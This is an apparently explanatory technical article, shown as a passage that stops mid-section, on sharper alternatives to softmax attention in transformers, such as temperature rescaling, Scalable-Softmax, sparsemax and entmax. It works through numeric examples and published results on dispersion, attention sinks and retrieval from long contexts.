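# Sharper alternatives to softmax attention and what they do to attention maps

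## What is an attention map, and why would anyone want a sharper one?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its one mechanism for carrying information between them is attention, which computes how much each token should take from every token available to it. Those amounts, laid out as a table, are an attention map. In nearly all transformers, a function called softmax computes these amounts, or weights, and it gives some weight to every available token, even irrelevant ones. Since 2016, researchers have proposed replacements and corrections that concentrate the weight on fewer tokens. Some want models that find facts in long documents more reliably, some want networks that run on simpler arithmetic, and some want maps that a person can read.

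### From tokens to a map

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and its form of attention. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Multiplying that vector by each of three learned matrices gives three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what information the token holds, and the value is the information itself.

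To find out how much one token should read from another, the network multiplies the query of the reading token with the key of the other, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then divides the sum by the square root of the vectors' length, which stops the result from growing merely because the vectors are long. (In the 2017 model the length was 64, so the divisor was 8.) The result is a score, which many papers call a logit. Softmax turns the scores s₁ to sₙ of one reading token into weights:

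wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

If the query of "loudly" has scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.1 with the keys of "dogs", "bark" and "loudly", the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.11, which add up to 12.98. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.09. The output for "loudly" is 0.57 times the value vector of "dogs", plus 0.35 times that of "bark", plus 0.09 times its own. Repeating the calculation for every token fills the map, with one row per reading token and one column per token read. The row for "bark" below assumes scores of 1 and 0.

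| Reading token | dogs | bark | loudly |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bark | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| loudly | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

The zeros in the upper right come from masking. A language model learns to predict the next token, so it must not use later tokens. The network sets their scores to minus infinity before it applies softmax.

A head is a set of query, key and value matrices with its own attention map. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads side by side in each attention layer and stacked the layers, so that each head could pick up a different relation between tokens. Models have grown since. The baseline in *Differential Transformer* (2024), a paper on one of the alternatives to softmax, is an ordinary transformer with 28 layers of 24 heads, which produces 672 maps for a single text.

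### No zeros, and rows that sum to one

Softmax gives every unmasked token a positive weight, even one with a very low score, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) points out that an exact zero would require an infinite gap between two scores.

The small weights that softmax gives to irrelevant tokens hardly matter in a short text, but they add up in a long one. Suppose one relevant token has a score 5 above all the others, and the others all score the same. Since exp(5) is about 148, the relevant token gets about 148 times the weight of any other token. Among 100 tokens its weight is 148/(148 + 99), or about 0.60. Among 1,000 tokens it is 0.13. Among 10,000 it is about 0.015, so more than 98 per cent of the weight falls on irrelevant tokens, even though the relevant token's lead in score hasn't changed.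 *Differential Transformer* calls the weight on irrelevant tokens attention noise. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, describe the effect as many weak contributions diluting the few that count, and give it as a reason to look for functions that can output exact zeros.

A lead of 5 is, if anything, generous for an average head. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) fed a source-code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in every head. The gap averaged 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger, though individual heads reached 14.78 and 32.74 respectively. Most tokens score above the minimum, so the best token's lead over a typical one is smaller than these figures. Veličković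 and colleagues call the thinning of weights "dispersion" and prove that softmax cannot avoid it while the scores stay within fixed bounds.

The other constraint is that every row sums to one. Softmax responds only to differences between scores, so three tokens that all score −10 get a third of the weight each, just as they would if they all scored 10. Suppose a head links each closing bracket to its opening bracket. In a paragraph without brackets, nothing is relevant to that head, but its weights still have to sum to one, so they go to irrelevant tokens.

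In trained language models, an attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much attention weight though it carries little relevant content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. One of their experiments shows how little the content of these tokens matters. They had Llama-2-13B read a book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text; lower is better) rose to 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60.

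Sinks are normal. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 0.3 of the weight on average, and by that measure 99 per cent of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have one. They admit that the cut-off is a matter of judgement. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, also require that the token contribute little despite its large weight. The usual explanation for sinks is that attention weights must sum to one, though *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces them in every architecture.

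### How to measure sharpness

A row is sharp when a few tokens receive most of its weight. A map is sparse when most of its weights are exactly zero, or at least below a stated threshold. Researchers measure sharpness and sparsity in several ways.

The most common measure is entropy, H = −Σ wⱼ ln wⱼ, which is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when n tokens share it equally. The row for "loudly" has an entropy of 0.90. The exponential of the entropy, called the effective number of attended tokens, is easier to picture. For "loudly", exp(0.90) is about 2.45, so the row is as spread out as an even split among roughly two and a half tokens. Some studies instead divide the entropy by ln n, so that it runs from 0 to 1 whatever the length of the text. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) does this for image patches.

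A cruder measure is the share of weights below a threshold. If researchers know which tokens matter, for example because they hid a fact in a long document and asked the model for it, they can add up the weight on that fact. This requires a specially built task, but it shows whether the weight is on the right tokens, which entropy and thresholds can't show.

Applied to the three-token row and to the rows of 100 and 10,000 tokens above, the measures come out as follows.

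| Tokens in the row | Largest weight | Entropy | Effective number | Entropy / ln n | Weights below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 2.45 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.51 | 12 | 0.55 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.15 | about 9,400 | 0.99 | 99.99% |

These measures disagree even on very simple rows. The largest weight is nearly the same with 3 tokens as with 100, yet the effective number is five times higher with 100, because the remaining 0.40 is spread over 99 tokens. Dividing the entropy by ln n reverses that ranking. The threshold makes the 10,000-token row look the sparsest, although it is the most dispersed, because with so many tokens even an equal split would put every weight below 0.01.

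Attention sinks can also make entropy misleading. If a row over 100 tokens puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly, its effective number of tokens is about 2.2. That row is very sharp by entropy, even though the head that produced it may be idle.

The entropy also depends on whether the heads are averaged before or after it is computed. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, averages the weights of all heads in a layer and then computes the entropy. The image study computes the entropy of each row within each head and then averages the results. Suppose two heads each put all their weight on one token, but on different tokens. The effective number is 1 if computed for each head separately, but 2 if computed after averaging the heads.

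The disagreement also appears in real models. Differential attention subtracts one softmax map from another, which is supposed to clean up the map. *Differential Transformer* reports a weight of 0.40 on a planted answer at the end of the context, against 0.09 for ordinary softmax. In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) trained their own version of the model and measured near-zero weights and entropy, after taking absolute values because subtraction leaves some weights negative. Outside the lowest layers, their differential maps had fewer near-zero weights and higher entropy than softmax maps. Both results can be true because a map can put more weight on the right token and still be less sparse. A claim that a method "sharpens attention" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

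### Why sharpen at all?

Most recent work aims for better retrieval from long contexts. Dispersion should make it harder for a model to find an answer that sits in one sentence of a long document, and models do have this difficulty. In a test from *Differential Transformer*, an ordinary softmax model with about 3 billion parameters had to find "magic numbers" assigned to cities in a text of 4,000 tokens. It was always right when the text contained one number, but its accuracy fell to 0.55 when the text contained six and it had to report two. The paper also found that the same kind of model put an attention weight of 0.09 on an answer at the very end of the context and 0.49 on noise. These results fit the idea that stray weight causes the errors, but a correlation doesn't prove it.

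Another motive is quantisation, which means storing and multiplying a network's numbers with fewer bits. It works badly when a few of the numbers are enormous. Bondarenko and colleagues trace these outliers to attention heads that need to add almost nothing, and do so by putting nearly all their weight on tokens with small value vectors. Pushing every other weight towards zero takes a very wide range of scores, which earlier layers have to produce extreme values to supply. Softmax never quite reaches zero, so training keeps widening the range. Rounding their ordinary BERT model (an older language model) to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 4.49 to an average of about 1,300. In a conference talk on *Differential Transformer*, Ye, Dong and colleagues make the related complaint that softmax can produce a sparse map only from widely spread scores, which makes training unstable. But quantisation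 requires a way for a head to add nothing, which is different from sharpness. A row with 0.9 of its weight on a sink is already sharp, and removing the sink could well make it less sharp.

Sharper maps might also be easier to interpret. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned in passing that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and showed some heads whose patterns seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. But the 672 maps per text are too many to read usefully, and a sink dominates most of them. Maps with fewer entries would be easier to look at, but they could still be a poor guide to which words produced the answer, even if the model retrieves more facts or survives rounding to 8 bits. The claim that sharper maps are easier to interpret therefore needs its own evidence, for instance from deleting the tokens with the most weight and checking whether the output changes. Researchers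 dispute how well even ordinary softmax maps do on such tests.

One reason for caution is that a head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight before adding up the results, so a token's contribution depends on both. In the "loudly" example, suppose the value vector of "dogs" has a length of 0.1 while the other two have a length of 1. The contributions then have lengths of about 0.06, 0.35 and 0.09, so "dogs" has the largest weight but contributes the least. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this effect in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, taking the length of each value vector after the head's final matrix multiplication. The separator token that marks the end of a passage received very large weights, but its vectors were so short that it contributed little. Across heads and passages, the larger the weight on a separator, the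 shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation for ordinary words was only −0.06, so weights alone are most misleading at the sinks.

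## Can softmax be kept sharp by rescaling its scores?

The simplest way to sharpen a softmax row is to multiply all its scores by a number greater than one. Doubling the scores in the row for "loudly" changes its weights from 0.57, 0.35 and 0.09 to 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02, and halving the scores gives 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. Researchers usually divide the scores by a temperature instead, so a multiplier of 2 is a temperature of 0.5, and lower temperatures make sharper rows. An ordinary transformer keeps the temperature at 1 and relies on training to push the scores far enough apart.

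### Why the weights thin out

Suppose every score in a row of n tokens lies between m and M. The exponential of the best score is then at most exp(M), while the total that softmax divides by is a sum of n terms, each at least exp(m). No weight in the row can therefore exceed

exp(M) / (n · exp(m)) = exp(M − m) / n

The numerator of the last fraction is fixed, so every weight, including the largest, tends to zero as n grows. For the average gap of 5.82 that Veličković and colleagues measured in the larger Gemma model, exp(M − m) is about 337. A head with that gap can't put more than 0.084 of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens, or more than 0.01 on any one of 34,000. For the most extreme head, with a gap of 32.74, the limit restricts the weights only beyond 100 trillion tokens.

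The argument holds only if the scores stay within fixed bounds, and the main theorem of Veličković and colleagues is that a transformer's scores do. A vocabulary is finite, so the vectors entering the first layer lie in a bounded region. The feedforward layers, which process each token separately, are continuous functions, so they map that region to another bounded one. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of value vectors, and an average can't lie outside the region spanned by the vectors it combines. The queries and keys in every layer are therefore bounded, and so are the scores, with limits that don't depend on the length of the text. For any trained model and any threshold, there is a text length beyond which every weight in every head that reads the whole text falls below that threshold.

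The theorem does not imply that attention will lose its sharpness at any particular length, and a head needs only a modest increase in its score gap to stay sharp on a much longer text. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million requires increasing the gap by 6.9. But Veličković and colleagues also prove that larger gaps require larger query and key matrices, which they think can lead to overfitting. Training also creates little pressure to widen the gap once a row is sharp at the training lengths.

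### Adjusting the temperature to the row

Veličković and colleagues tested how dispersion affects accuracy by training a small network with a single attention head to identify the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. They trained the network on sets of 5 to 16 items and tested it on sets of up to 16,384. Accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent to 12.4 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and the head's weights spread out towards an even split.

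Dispersion is probably only part of the cause. When priorities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best item and the runner-up is about 0.06 in a set of 16 and 0.00006 in a set of 16,384, so picking the best item from a larger set also requires much finer distinctions. Veličković and colleagues found that the wrong item sometimes gets the highest score in large sets, so they advise against a temperature of zero, which would give that item all the weight.

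Their remedy, adaptive temperature, sharpens a row according to how spread out it already is. The network first computes the ordinary softmax weights and their entropy H, then multiplies the scores by

−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴

and applies softmax again. It leaves the row alone if H is 0.5 or less, or if the multiplier would flatten the row. Veličković and colleagues obtained the formula from examples in which the right item did not have the highest score. For each one they searched for the temperature that gave the right item the most weight, and then fitted a curve to the results. The earlier row of 100 tokens, with one token 5 ahead of the rest, has an entropy of 2.51. The formula gives a multiplier of about 2.2, which raises the leading token's weight from 0.60 to 0.998.

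Applied to the trained network without any further training, the method helped a little:

| Items in the set | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 89.7% | 70.1% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 89.9% | 72.5% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

These are averages over ten training runs, and the gains on large sets are statistically significant, but none exceeds four percentage points. Veličković and colleagues stress that the theorem still applies to this method. The multiplier peaks at about 2.4, so the scores are still bounded. The curve is also useless far outside the range of its data. For the earlier row of 10,000 tokens, which has an entropy of 9.15, it gives a multiplier of about −40.

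Adaptive temperature was harder to apply to a full language model, Gemma 2B. Adding it after training did not work well on CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which a model carries out thirty standard algorithms in text. Numbers in the benchmark often span several tokens, so a head that reads a number shouldn't put all its weight on one token. When Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned the model with adaptive temperature in place, it beat an ordinary fine-tuned model on nearly all the algorithms. The exceptions included Heapsort and Bubble Sort, whose inputs take up much of the context, and the researchers suspect that these texts were too long for the fitted curve.

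### Scaling with the length of the text

A multiplier that grows with n can do what a bounded one can't. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by s log n, where n is the number of tokens available in the row and s is a number that each head learns. The weights become

wⱼ = n^(s·zⱼ) / (n^(s·z₁) + … + n^(s·zₙ))

where z₁ to zₙ are the scores. Suppose one relevant token leads all the others by a gap g, and the others score the same. Its weight is then n^(sg) / (n^(sg) + n − 1). The n − 1 irrelevant tokens pull the weight down in proportion to their number, while the relevant token's term grows as n to the power sg. If sg is above 1, the relevant token wins and its weight approaches 1. If sg is below 1, its weight tends to zero, as it would under ordinary softmax, only more slowly.

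| Tokens in the row | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, gap of 5.53 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Scalable-Softmax, sg = 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Scalable-Softmax, sg = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scalable-Softmax, sg = 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

So a head can still spread its weight widely by keeping its scores within about 1/s of one another. With rescaling, the margin by which a score must exceed the others to stand out stays the same as the text gets longer.

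Nakanishi arrived at the logarithmic multiplier by training a 162-million-parameter model with a separate learned multiplier for every row length from 1 to 1,024. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Others had already proposed similar rules. Veličković and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Chiang and Cholak that also multiplies scores by log n. Length-adaptive entmax combines a length-dependent multiplier with a function that, unlike softmax, can output exact zeros.

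Nakanishi then trained models of the same size on about 419 billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024. Scalable-Softmax lowered the training loss by only about 0.008, but it made a much larger difference on longer texts. To prepare the models for these, Nakanishi changed a constant in their rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, and did not train them further. The ordinary model's loss then rose markedly with length, while the Scalable-Softmax model's loss stayed low up to about 10,000 tokens. The new constant made the ordinary model worse even on short texts, so part of the Scalable-Softmax model's advantage must come from tolerating that change better, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dispersion.

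The retrieval test gives more direct evidence about the maps. After fine-tuning on question answering, the models had to find a seven-digit "magic number" for a named city in a long text. The ordinary model failed beyond short contexts, while the Scalable-Softmax model still found most numbers at about ten times the training length. Nakanishi also added up the weight each head put on the number in 100 texts of 8,000 tokens. The best head put almost no weight on it in the ordinary model but a large weight in the Scalable-Softmax model. Across models, a larger weight tended to go with a better chance of a correct answer.

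Training loss was a poor guide to retrieval in two variants. Fixing s at 1 for all heads left the loss nearly unchanged but made retrieval noticeably worse. Adding a learned constant to the multiplier, making it s log n + b, gave the lowest training loss of all but also hurt retrieval. Perhaps the constant makes it easy to fit the lengths seen in training, so the model relies too little on the s log n term, which matters at longer lengths.

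Adding Scalable-Softmax to a finished model helped less than training with it from the start. Nakanishi set s to 0.168, which makes the multiplier average 1 over the training lengths. The multiplier is about 1.5 at 10,000 tokens but 0.39 at 10 tokens. The low value flattens the attention weights, which may explain why the converted model did worse on short contexts. Switching to Scalable-Softmax for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps brought the loss close to that of a model trained with it throughout, but retrieval was still much worse.

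### A temperature for each token

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Selective Attention* that some words need sharper rows than others, which is a reason besides text length to vary the temperature. In their example, "Hinton" and "scientist" have related meanings, so their vectors should be similar, but "Hinton" names a particular person and should draw on a narrower part of the context. Their method, selective self-attention, gives each reading token its own multiplier. *Selective Attention Improves Transformer* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) had proposed an unrelated method a month earlier, which reduces attention to tokens that are no longer needed.

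In an ordinary head, one matrix has to produce both the query's direction, which largely determines which tokens score highest, and its length, which determines how far apart the scores are. If two token vectors are only 0.1 apart, and the head must turn them into queries of length 5 and length 1, the matrix has to stretch some directions by a factor of at least (5 − 1)/0.1 = 40. With a separate multiplier for each token, as in selective self-attention, a factor of 5 is enough. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Pythia, a small open language model, with and without selective self-attention, and found that the ordinary version had query-key matrices about three times as large. Its attention rows were still less sharp. By a measure similar to the effective number of attended tokens, they were as spread out as an even split over 39 per cent of the available tokens, against 26 per cent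 with selective self-attention.

The multiplier for a token x at position n is

τ(x) = tanh(f(x)) + 1 + σ(α) log n

where f is a small learned network, tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, and σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. The last term is close to Nakanishi's rule. Zhang and colleagues, who did not set out to extend the context, found that it helped less than the token term, though more consistently.

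They apply the multiplier to queries rather than keys, because scaling a key changes only one score in the row. In the row for "loudly", multiplying the key of "bark" by 1.5 would raise its score from 1.5 to 2.25, above the 2 for "dogs". Scaling the query by a positive number multiplies every score in the row equally, so their order stays the same. A negative multiplier would reverse the order. Zhang and colleagues allow for one in principle, but the formula above can't produce it.

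On standard benchmarks the gains are small. Average accuracy rose from 38.9 to 40.5 per cent for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained from scratch, and from 63.2 to 63.9 per cent for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Accuracy at finding a five-digit passkey in filler text rose much more, from 56.9 to 74.4 per cent for the small Pythia model and from 77.6 to 89.5 per cent for an earlier Llama. These gains can't all be credited to sharper maps, because the full method also scales each token's value vector by a learned factor, which can suppress a noisy token without visibly changing the map.

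### Training can sharpen softmax by itself

Many heads in trained models have very sharp rows, which is odd if softmax is bound to disperse. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) explains this as an effect of training, which drives softmax towards concentrated rows even when the task doesn't need them.

Varre and colleagues study a simplified attention head with trainable scores and value vectors, and they treat training as a continuous process instead of a series of steps. All tokens start with equal weight, but one value vector is slightly more useful than the others, so training raises that token's score. Because value vectors with more weight receive larger updates, this one improves faster than the rest, which raises the token's score further. With the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, they prove that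 all the attention weight eventually concentrates on that token. Convergence is very slow, since the bound on the other weights shrinks only with the logarithm of training time. With the squared loss used in regression, the error vanishes too quickly for the process to finish, so the weight is only partly concentrated.

The effect depends on the attention function. In simulations of the simplified head, squaring the scores and dividing by their total produced it, but sigmoid and ReLU, which turn each score into a weight independently of the others, did not. Varre and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers to complete a repeated pair of tokens after a run of random ones, and counted the heads that put over 90 per cent of their weight on the first token when processing the random part. Functions that give positive weights and divide by the row's total produced more such heads than the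 same functions without the division. This held only when the loss also covered the random part; otherwise, almost no such heads formed with any function. In two existing 7-billion-parameter language models that were trained alike except for the attention function, the top token took a larger share of the row's weight under softmax than under sigmoid.

These findings are compatible with dispersion because Varre and colleagues continue training with a fixed number of tokens, while Veličković and colleagues add tokens to a model that is already trained. Suppose training on 13-token sequences raises the weight of one token to 0.99. Its score must then be about 7.1 higher than the others. With the same difference in scores, its weight in a text of 10,000 tokens is 0.11. Varre and colleagues used at most 13 tokens at a time with the transformers they trained and at most 256 with the 7-billion-parameter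 models, so their experiments don't show how sharp attention stays in long texts.

A sharp row can be misleading. In another experiment, any single token was enough to identify the sequence's class, so spreading attention evenly would have worked perfectly. A softmax model with one layer and one head still concentrated on a few tokens, and replacing the token it weighted most with one from another class often changed its answer. Its map correctly showed that the model relied on that token, even though the token was no more informative than its neighbours. The replacement had less effect in models with more heads and layers, whose heads concentrated on different tokens.

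### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Multiplying a row's scores by c has the same effect as raising each weight to the power c and dividing by the new total. One can therefore sharpen a finished map without running the model again, but the result shows nothing new about which tokens the head prefers. A model trained with rescaling can learn different queries and keys, and so rank the tokens differently, but rescaling itself doesn't change the order of the scores.

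Rescaling keeps the weights in the same order, which is a drawback when that order is wrong. If a row gives 0.5 to an irrelevant token, 0.4 to the relevant one and 0.1 to a third, doubling the scores changes the weights to 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The row is sharper, but the relevant token has lost weight. Sinks also grow. In the earlier row with 0.9 of its weight on the first token and the rest spread over 99 others, doubling the scores raises the first token's share to 0.9999.

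Rescaling also leaves every weight above zero and every row summing to one. In the Scalable-Softmax example with 10,000 tokens, the 9,999 irrelevant tokens still share 0.14 of the weight. No multiplier helps a head that has nothing relevant to attend to.

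## What changes when irrelevant tokens can receive exactly zero weight?

Rescaling can make a softmax weight tiny but never zero. In 2016, André Martins and Ramón Astudillo proposed sparsemax, which also turns scores into weights that sum to one, but gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. In 2019, Ben Peters, Vlad Niculae and Martins introduced α-entmax, a family of functions that ranges from softmax at α = 1 to sparsemax at α = 2. Researchers first tried these functions in transformers on translation, partly because they hoped to get clearer attention maps. More recently, researchers have applied them to long texts, where zero weights might prevent the dispersion that is unavoidable with softmax.

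### Subtracting a threshold

Sparsemax treats the scores in a row as a point in space and finds the closest point that is a valid row of weights. With three tokens, the valid rows form a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one token, each edge gives one token zero weight, and the points inside, where softmax's output always falls, give some weight to all three. The scores for "loudly" (2, 1.5 and 0.1) lie outside the triangle, and the closest point to them is on an edge, at 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

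Finding the closest point, which mathematicians call projection, comes down to subtracting a threshold τ from every score and replacing negative results with zero:

wⱼ = max(0, sⱼ − τ)

The threshold τ has to make the weights sum to one. An algorithm can find it by sorting the scores from highest to lowest and adding tokens one at a time. After each addition, it computes the threshold that would make the weights of the tokens so far sum to one, which is their total score minus 1, divided by their number. It stops when a token's score falls below the threshold computed with that token included, and uses the previous threshold. In the example, "dogs" alone gives (2 − 1)/1 = 1, and "dogs" and "bark" give (3.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25. Adding "loudly" would give (3.6 − 1)/3 = 0.87, which is above its score of 0.1, so "loudly" is excluded and τ is 1.25.

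The general formula for α-entmax is

wⱼ = max(0, (α − 1)sⱼ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The formula gives sparsemax at α = 2 and approaches softmax as α approaches 1. The most common choice in between is α = 1.5, where the formula halves the scores, subtracts the threshold τ and squares any positive remainder. The halved scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.05, and τ is about 0.179. The first two leave 0.821 and 0.571, which square to weights of 0.67 and 0.33, while the third falls below τ and gets a weight of exactly zero.

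| Function | dogs | bark | loudly | Effective number | Gap that ensures a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 2.45 | none |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.88 | 2 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.75 | 1 |

The last column shows how far below the highest score a token must be to get zero weight regardless of the other scores. In general, that gap is 1/(α − 1). A smaller gap can be enough. The token "loudly" is only 1.9 behind "dogs" but still gets zero weight, because "bark" also takes a share of the weight, which raises the threshold.

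The weights in each row still sum to one, as they do under softmax, so a head must assign weight to some tokens even when none are relevant.

### A zero weight stops the gradient

Neural networks learn by following gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. Under softmax, every score in a row affects the output. Raising the score of "loudly" by 0.1 raises its weight from 0.085 to 0.093 and lowers the other two weights slightly. Under 1.5-entmax, that score could rise from 0.1 to 0.36 before any weight changed, and under sparsemax it could rise to 1.25. The gradient for the score is exactly zero until it passes that threshold.

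If "loudly" was relevant after all, this row provides no gradient to raise its score. The score can still rise indirectly, because all tokens and texts share the same query and key matrices, which are also updated by gradients from other rows. When one token has all the weight in a row, none of the scores in that row gets a gradient. Softmax has a milder version of the problem. A token with a weight of 0.0001 gets a gradient too small to matter much, but softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every score can still get some gradient.

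A zero in the map also means that the token contributes nothing to the head's output for that row. Removing "loudly" from the row would leave the output of a 1.5-entmax or sparsemax head unchanged, while under softmax it would raise the other two weights to 0.62 and 0.38. This holds only for a single row of a single head, and information from a token with zero weight there can still reach the model's output through other heads or layers.

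### Learning α separately for each head

Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, were the first to use entmax in transformers. They reasoned that one value of α would not suit every head, because some heads pick out single words while others spread their weight over phrases. Their translation model has 144 heads, split equally between encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and attention from the decoder to the encoder. Each head has its own α between 1 and 2, trained along with the model's other parameters. To make this possible, they derived a formula for how the attention weights change with α.

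In the heads that Correia and colleagues tracked, α mostly fell towards softmax at first. After about a thousand training steps, it rose again in some heads, making them sparser. In one head, α dropped to about 1.3 before ending near 2. They suggest that spread-out attention helps while the model is still uncertain. This fits the gradient problem, since a head that starts out very sparse gets little information about the tokens it ignores.

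By the end of training, the heads that read the source sentence had split into two groups, one with α near 2 and one with α between 1 and 1.5. Each of the other two kinds of head formed a single group. Many heads with learned α gave some weight to every available token, whereas a model with α fixed at 1.5 had mostly sparse heads. Translation quality fell very little or improved slightly. On four language pairs, the model with learned α beat softmax by 0.11 to 0.91 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, but trained at 75 per cent of softmax's speed.

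Correia and colleagues also measured how much the heads in a layer differ in where they attend, as the entropy of their average row minus the average entropy of their rows. Both entmax models had more diverse heads than the softmax model by this measure, but sharpening alone can produce that result. Suppose two heads score two tokens in opposite ways, so that softmax gives one head weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other 0.4 and 0.6. The difference between them is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sparsemax applied to the same scores gives 0.70 and 0.30, and the difference rises to 0.12. The measure therefore can't show how far the heads had specialised.

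Most of the identifiable head roles already existed under softmax and were somewhat cleaner with entmax. In the model with learned α, four heads attended mainly to the previous token, with a median weight of 95.9 per cent on it. The softmax model had three such heads, with a median of 93.5 per cent. Another head in the learned-α model, with α = 1.91, connected the pieces of words that the tokeniser had split. Correia and colleagues scored heads on how much weight they kept within such a word, and the best two in this model reached 88.5 and 89.8 per cent, while no softmax head exceeded 80. A third role, linking question words to the question mark at the end of the sentence, did not need sparsity. The head that did this had an α of only 1.05 and an average weight of 99.5 per cent, and the softmax model had a similar head at 98.5 per cent. Correia and colleagues found these roles by looking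 for patterns in the maps, and did not test whether the maps explain the translations.

*Adaptive Transformers for Learning Multimodal Representations* (2020) extended the learned α to models that combine several types of input, and *Adaptive Sparse and Monotonic Attention for Transformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) extended it to speech. The recent language models that use entmax mostly keep α at 1.5. Some learn how to rescale the scores instead, which also makes attention rows sparser or denser.

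### Can entmax escape dispersion?

Adding a token to a softmax row always takes weight from the others, but under entmax a new token that scores below the threshold leaves the other weights unchanged. In the earlier example of one relevant token with a lead of 5, softmax gives that token 0.60 of the weight among 100 tokens and 0.015 among 10,000, whereas 1.5-entmax gives it all the weight however many tokens there are. With a lead of 1, the token's weight under 1.5-entmax falls from 0.34 among 100 tokens to 0.26 among 10,000 and never drops below 0.25, while under softmax it falls from 0.027 to 0.0003.

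Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) generalize this in terms of entropy in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. With bounded scores, the entropy of a softmax row approaches ln n, its value when the weight is split evenly across all n tokens. The entropy of an entmax row can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens with positive weight. If that number grows more slowly than n, for instance as its square root, the row never comes close to an even split.

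Entmax doesn't guarantee that only a few tokens receive nonzero weight. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 5, however many tokens there are. Then 1.5-entmax gives weight to 17 tokens out of 100 and to about 360 out of 10,000. The share falls, but the largest weight still drops from 0.17 to 0.008 because more tokens score close to the top. With softmax, the largest weight among 10,000 tokens would be even smaller, at 0.0005. Entmax therefore removes the weight that accumulates on clearly irrelevant tokens, but it can't single out the right token when many others score almost as high.

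Vasylenko and colleagues give two further reasons to expect sparse attention to help with long texts. Earlier work had shown that under softmax, the final vectors for a text and for the same text with one more token become harder to tell apart as the text grows. In an example built to test this, entmax kept them distinct up to 128,000 tokens. The other reason is that sparse attention leaves fewer routes for gradients to travel back through the network during training, so each route can carry a stronger signal. With 1,000 tokens and four layers, there are roughly 1,000⁴ routes, or a trillion, but only 10,000 if each token reads from just ten others. In an eight-layer network trained to copy text, gradients did stay larger with entmax, and the difference grew with length.

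### From 64 tokens to 65,000

Entmax can also ignore too much. When scores vary at random, the gap between the highest and the lowest grows with the number of tokens, so a function with a fixed temperature can become too sharp in long texts. Adaptive-scalable entmax (ASEntmax), the method that Vasylenko and colleagues propose, therefore multiplies the scores by

δ + β(log n)^γ

before applying 1.5-entmax. Here δ is a constant, and each head computes β and γ from the vector of the reading token. With γ = 1 the multiplier grows with log n, as in Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax. A negative γ makes it shrink with length, which spreads the weight more widely.

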